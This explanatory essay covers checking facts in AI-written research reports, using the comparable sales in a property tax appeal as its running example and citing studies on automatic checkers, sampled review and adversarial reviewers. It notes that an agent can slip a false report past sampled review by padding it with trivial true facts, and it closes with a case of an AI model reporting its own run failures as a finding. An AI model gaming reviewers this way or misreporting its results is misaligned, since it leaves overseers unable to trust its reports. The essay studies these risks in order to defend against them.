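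When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool uses from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suspect that the models mixed up facts from too many pages. If that is the cause, an agent should save each register entry as it finds it and fill in the table of sales from the saved copies.

The true figures may be somewhat better. The AI judge failed a claim when the judge was unsure, and the software assumed that a link covered every unlinked sentence before it in the passage, which the model may not have intended. The models are also several releases old. But *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey from August, still describes automatically checking sources at scale as an unsolved problem.

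Automatic checks are at least cheap. *DEER* (2025), a test of AI-written expert reports, includes a checker that picks the two most relevant passages from a source and uses a model to judge whether they support the claim. It costs $0.95 per 1,000 claims and judged 77.0% of ordinary claims correctly. If it checked 20 claims, one of them false, and was equally likely to be wrong about true and false ones, it would wrongly flag about four true claims. A person could use the flags to decide which claims to check first, but an agent shouldn't delete a claim just because the checker flagged it.

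Checkers may also struggle to agree on what a document leaves out. In the audit of medical notes, the AI judges upheld 32.2% of the possible errors in doses and measurements but only 6.1% of the possible omissions. Many of the rejected omissions may not have been errors. Still, deciding whether a missing detail should have been included takes more judgment than checking whether a dose is right. Deciding whether a list of sales is one-sided takes the same kind of judgment, so the procedure lists the similar sales that the draft left out.

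### Checking everything, a sample, or only what matters

When software can search the register, the agent should check every sale. A model could check 20 claims for about two cents at the DEER price. A person who took three minutes per sale would need an hour to look up 20. That is reasonable for an appeal but slow for a report with several hundred facts, and some registers charge for each copy. In those cases, it is tempting to check fewer facts.

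Checking a random sample of sales is a weak way to clear a single report. If one of 20 sales is invented, a check of five will miss it 75% of the time. At the 5% invention rate used earlier, confirming five sales lowers the chance that the report contains an invented sale only from 64% to 54%, because any of the other 15 could still be invented.

A reviewer who checks a fixed number of claims is more likely to miss the false ones in a longer report. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) calculates how often a document with two false claims passes when a reviewer checks five of its claims. It passes 22% of the time if it has 10 claims and 88% of the time if it has 80. An agent can therefore make a bad report more likely to pass by adding true but trivial facts.

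Suppose the reviewer initially thinks that an 80-claim document is equally likely to be clean or to contain two false claims. Five checks that find no error raise the chance that it is clean from 50% to only 53%. To reach 90%, the reviewer would have to check 53 of the 80 claims and find no error. Bańka and Chudziak assumed that the reviewer never makes a mistake, so a real reviewer would need more checks.

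Sampling is better for measuring how often an agent makes errors across many reports. The risk of getting caught may also discourage a person from forging a register extract, but it won't keep a model from inventing a sale by accident.

The other option is to check only the facts the conclusion depends on. *Selective Verification in Centralized Admissions* (2026) explores this idea for school places, which families can claim priority for by, for example, living nearby. In its baseline model, waiting to check a claim until it reached a school removed 62.6% of the checks. Checking only claims that could change the school's choice removed over a third of the rest, leaving fewer than a quarter of the original checks. But checking only the claims of children who got places could miss a false claim that had pushed another child out and changed who got in elsewhere.

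House sales can interact in a similar way. Suppose the agent checks only the median sale, which is Sale B in the five-sale draft. It corrects B's price, which makes Sale A the new median at $515,000. The agent confirms Sale A and stops. The list still supports a $5,000 cut and still contains the invented Sale D and Sale E, which was between family members.

Testing each sale by removing it wouldn't help. Removing either Sale D or Sale E alone gives a median of $517,600, so the assessment of $520,000 still looks too high. The median rises above the assessment only if both are removed. An agent using this test would decide that neither sale needed checking.

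It makes more sense for software to check every fact that a register covers and for people to spend their time on the facts that matter most. In an appeal, those are the adjustments, the suitability of each sale and any sale missing from the register.

The timing of checks can matter too. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) compared ways of checking AI agents that write software. The agents solved 76.6% of problems when checked only as they finished, which covered 4% of their steps, and 75.0% when checked every fifth step, which covered 21%. The difference is small and the task is very different, but the result gives some support to checking the sales just before the agent delivers its report.

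Extra checks can also introduce errors. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) found that always asking a model to verify its answers to mathematics problems sometimes changed a right answer to a wrong one. The procedure therefore shows both versions when a price differs from the register, so a person can see what changed.

### What an appeal has that a research report lacks

In an appeal, the assessor has records of local sales and a reason to find fault with the owner's list. Most research reports have no such opponent. The reader usually asked for the report because they didn't know the answer, so they would have trouble noticing a false one.

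Expert reviewers can become much more accurate when an opponent must submit evidence to challenge a verdict. In *DeepFact* (Huang, 2026), specialists with PhD-level knowledge judged whether claims in AI-written reports were true. Without help, they correctly judged 60.8% of a hidden set of claims with known answers. In later rounds, an AI checker that disagreed with a recorded verdict had to submit evidence, and the specialists decided who was right. After four rounds, their accuracy reached 90.9%.

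A developer could copy this by giving a second agent its own access to the register and telling it to look for reasons to reject each sale. That agent should have to cite a register entry for each objection; otherwise it may reject good sales just to have something to report. It would still be a weaker opponent than an assessor, who knows the area and has to defend the assessment.

A property tax appeal also concerns only what one property was worth on one date, and much of the evidence is in one or two registers. A research agent writing a report on whether property taxes force older people to move would need facts from surveys, interviews and academic studies. It might have to mark most of its important claims "not checkable", as it would a claim about the cause of a worker's injury.

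Registers can also be wrong. Cook County's records listed a 21-year-old condo building as a century old, and an agent that relied on them would have marked the wrong age "confirmed". Because "confirmed" means only that the draft matches a particular register, the report should name that register beside the status.

A true record can also lead to a false conclusion. Rasheed and colleagues explain that search tools tend to find sources on the same topic as a claim, whether those sources support or contradict it. They describe AI agents that planned chemical reactions correctly but took the conditions from papers that had used different ingredients. The papers were real but didn't match the planned reactions, just as a property tax appeal can cite a real sale of a house that isn't comparable.

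In a clearer example from Epoch AI's earlier round of tests, Hong and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra run a small experiment on other AI models. Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. That conclusion was wrong, even though a checker could have looked up and confirmed every failed run.
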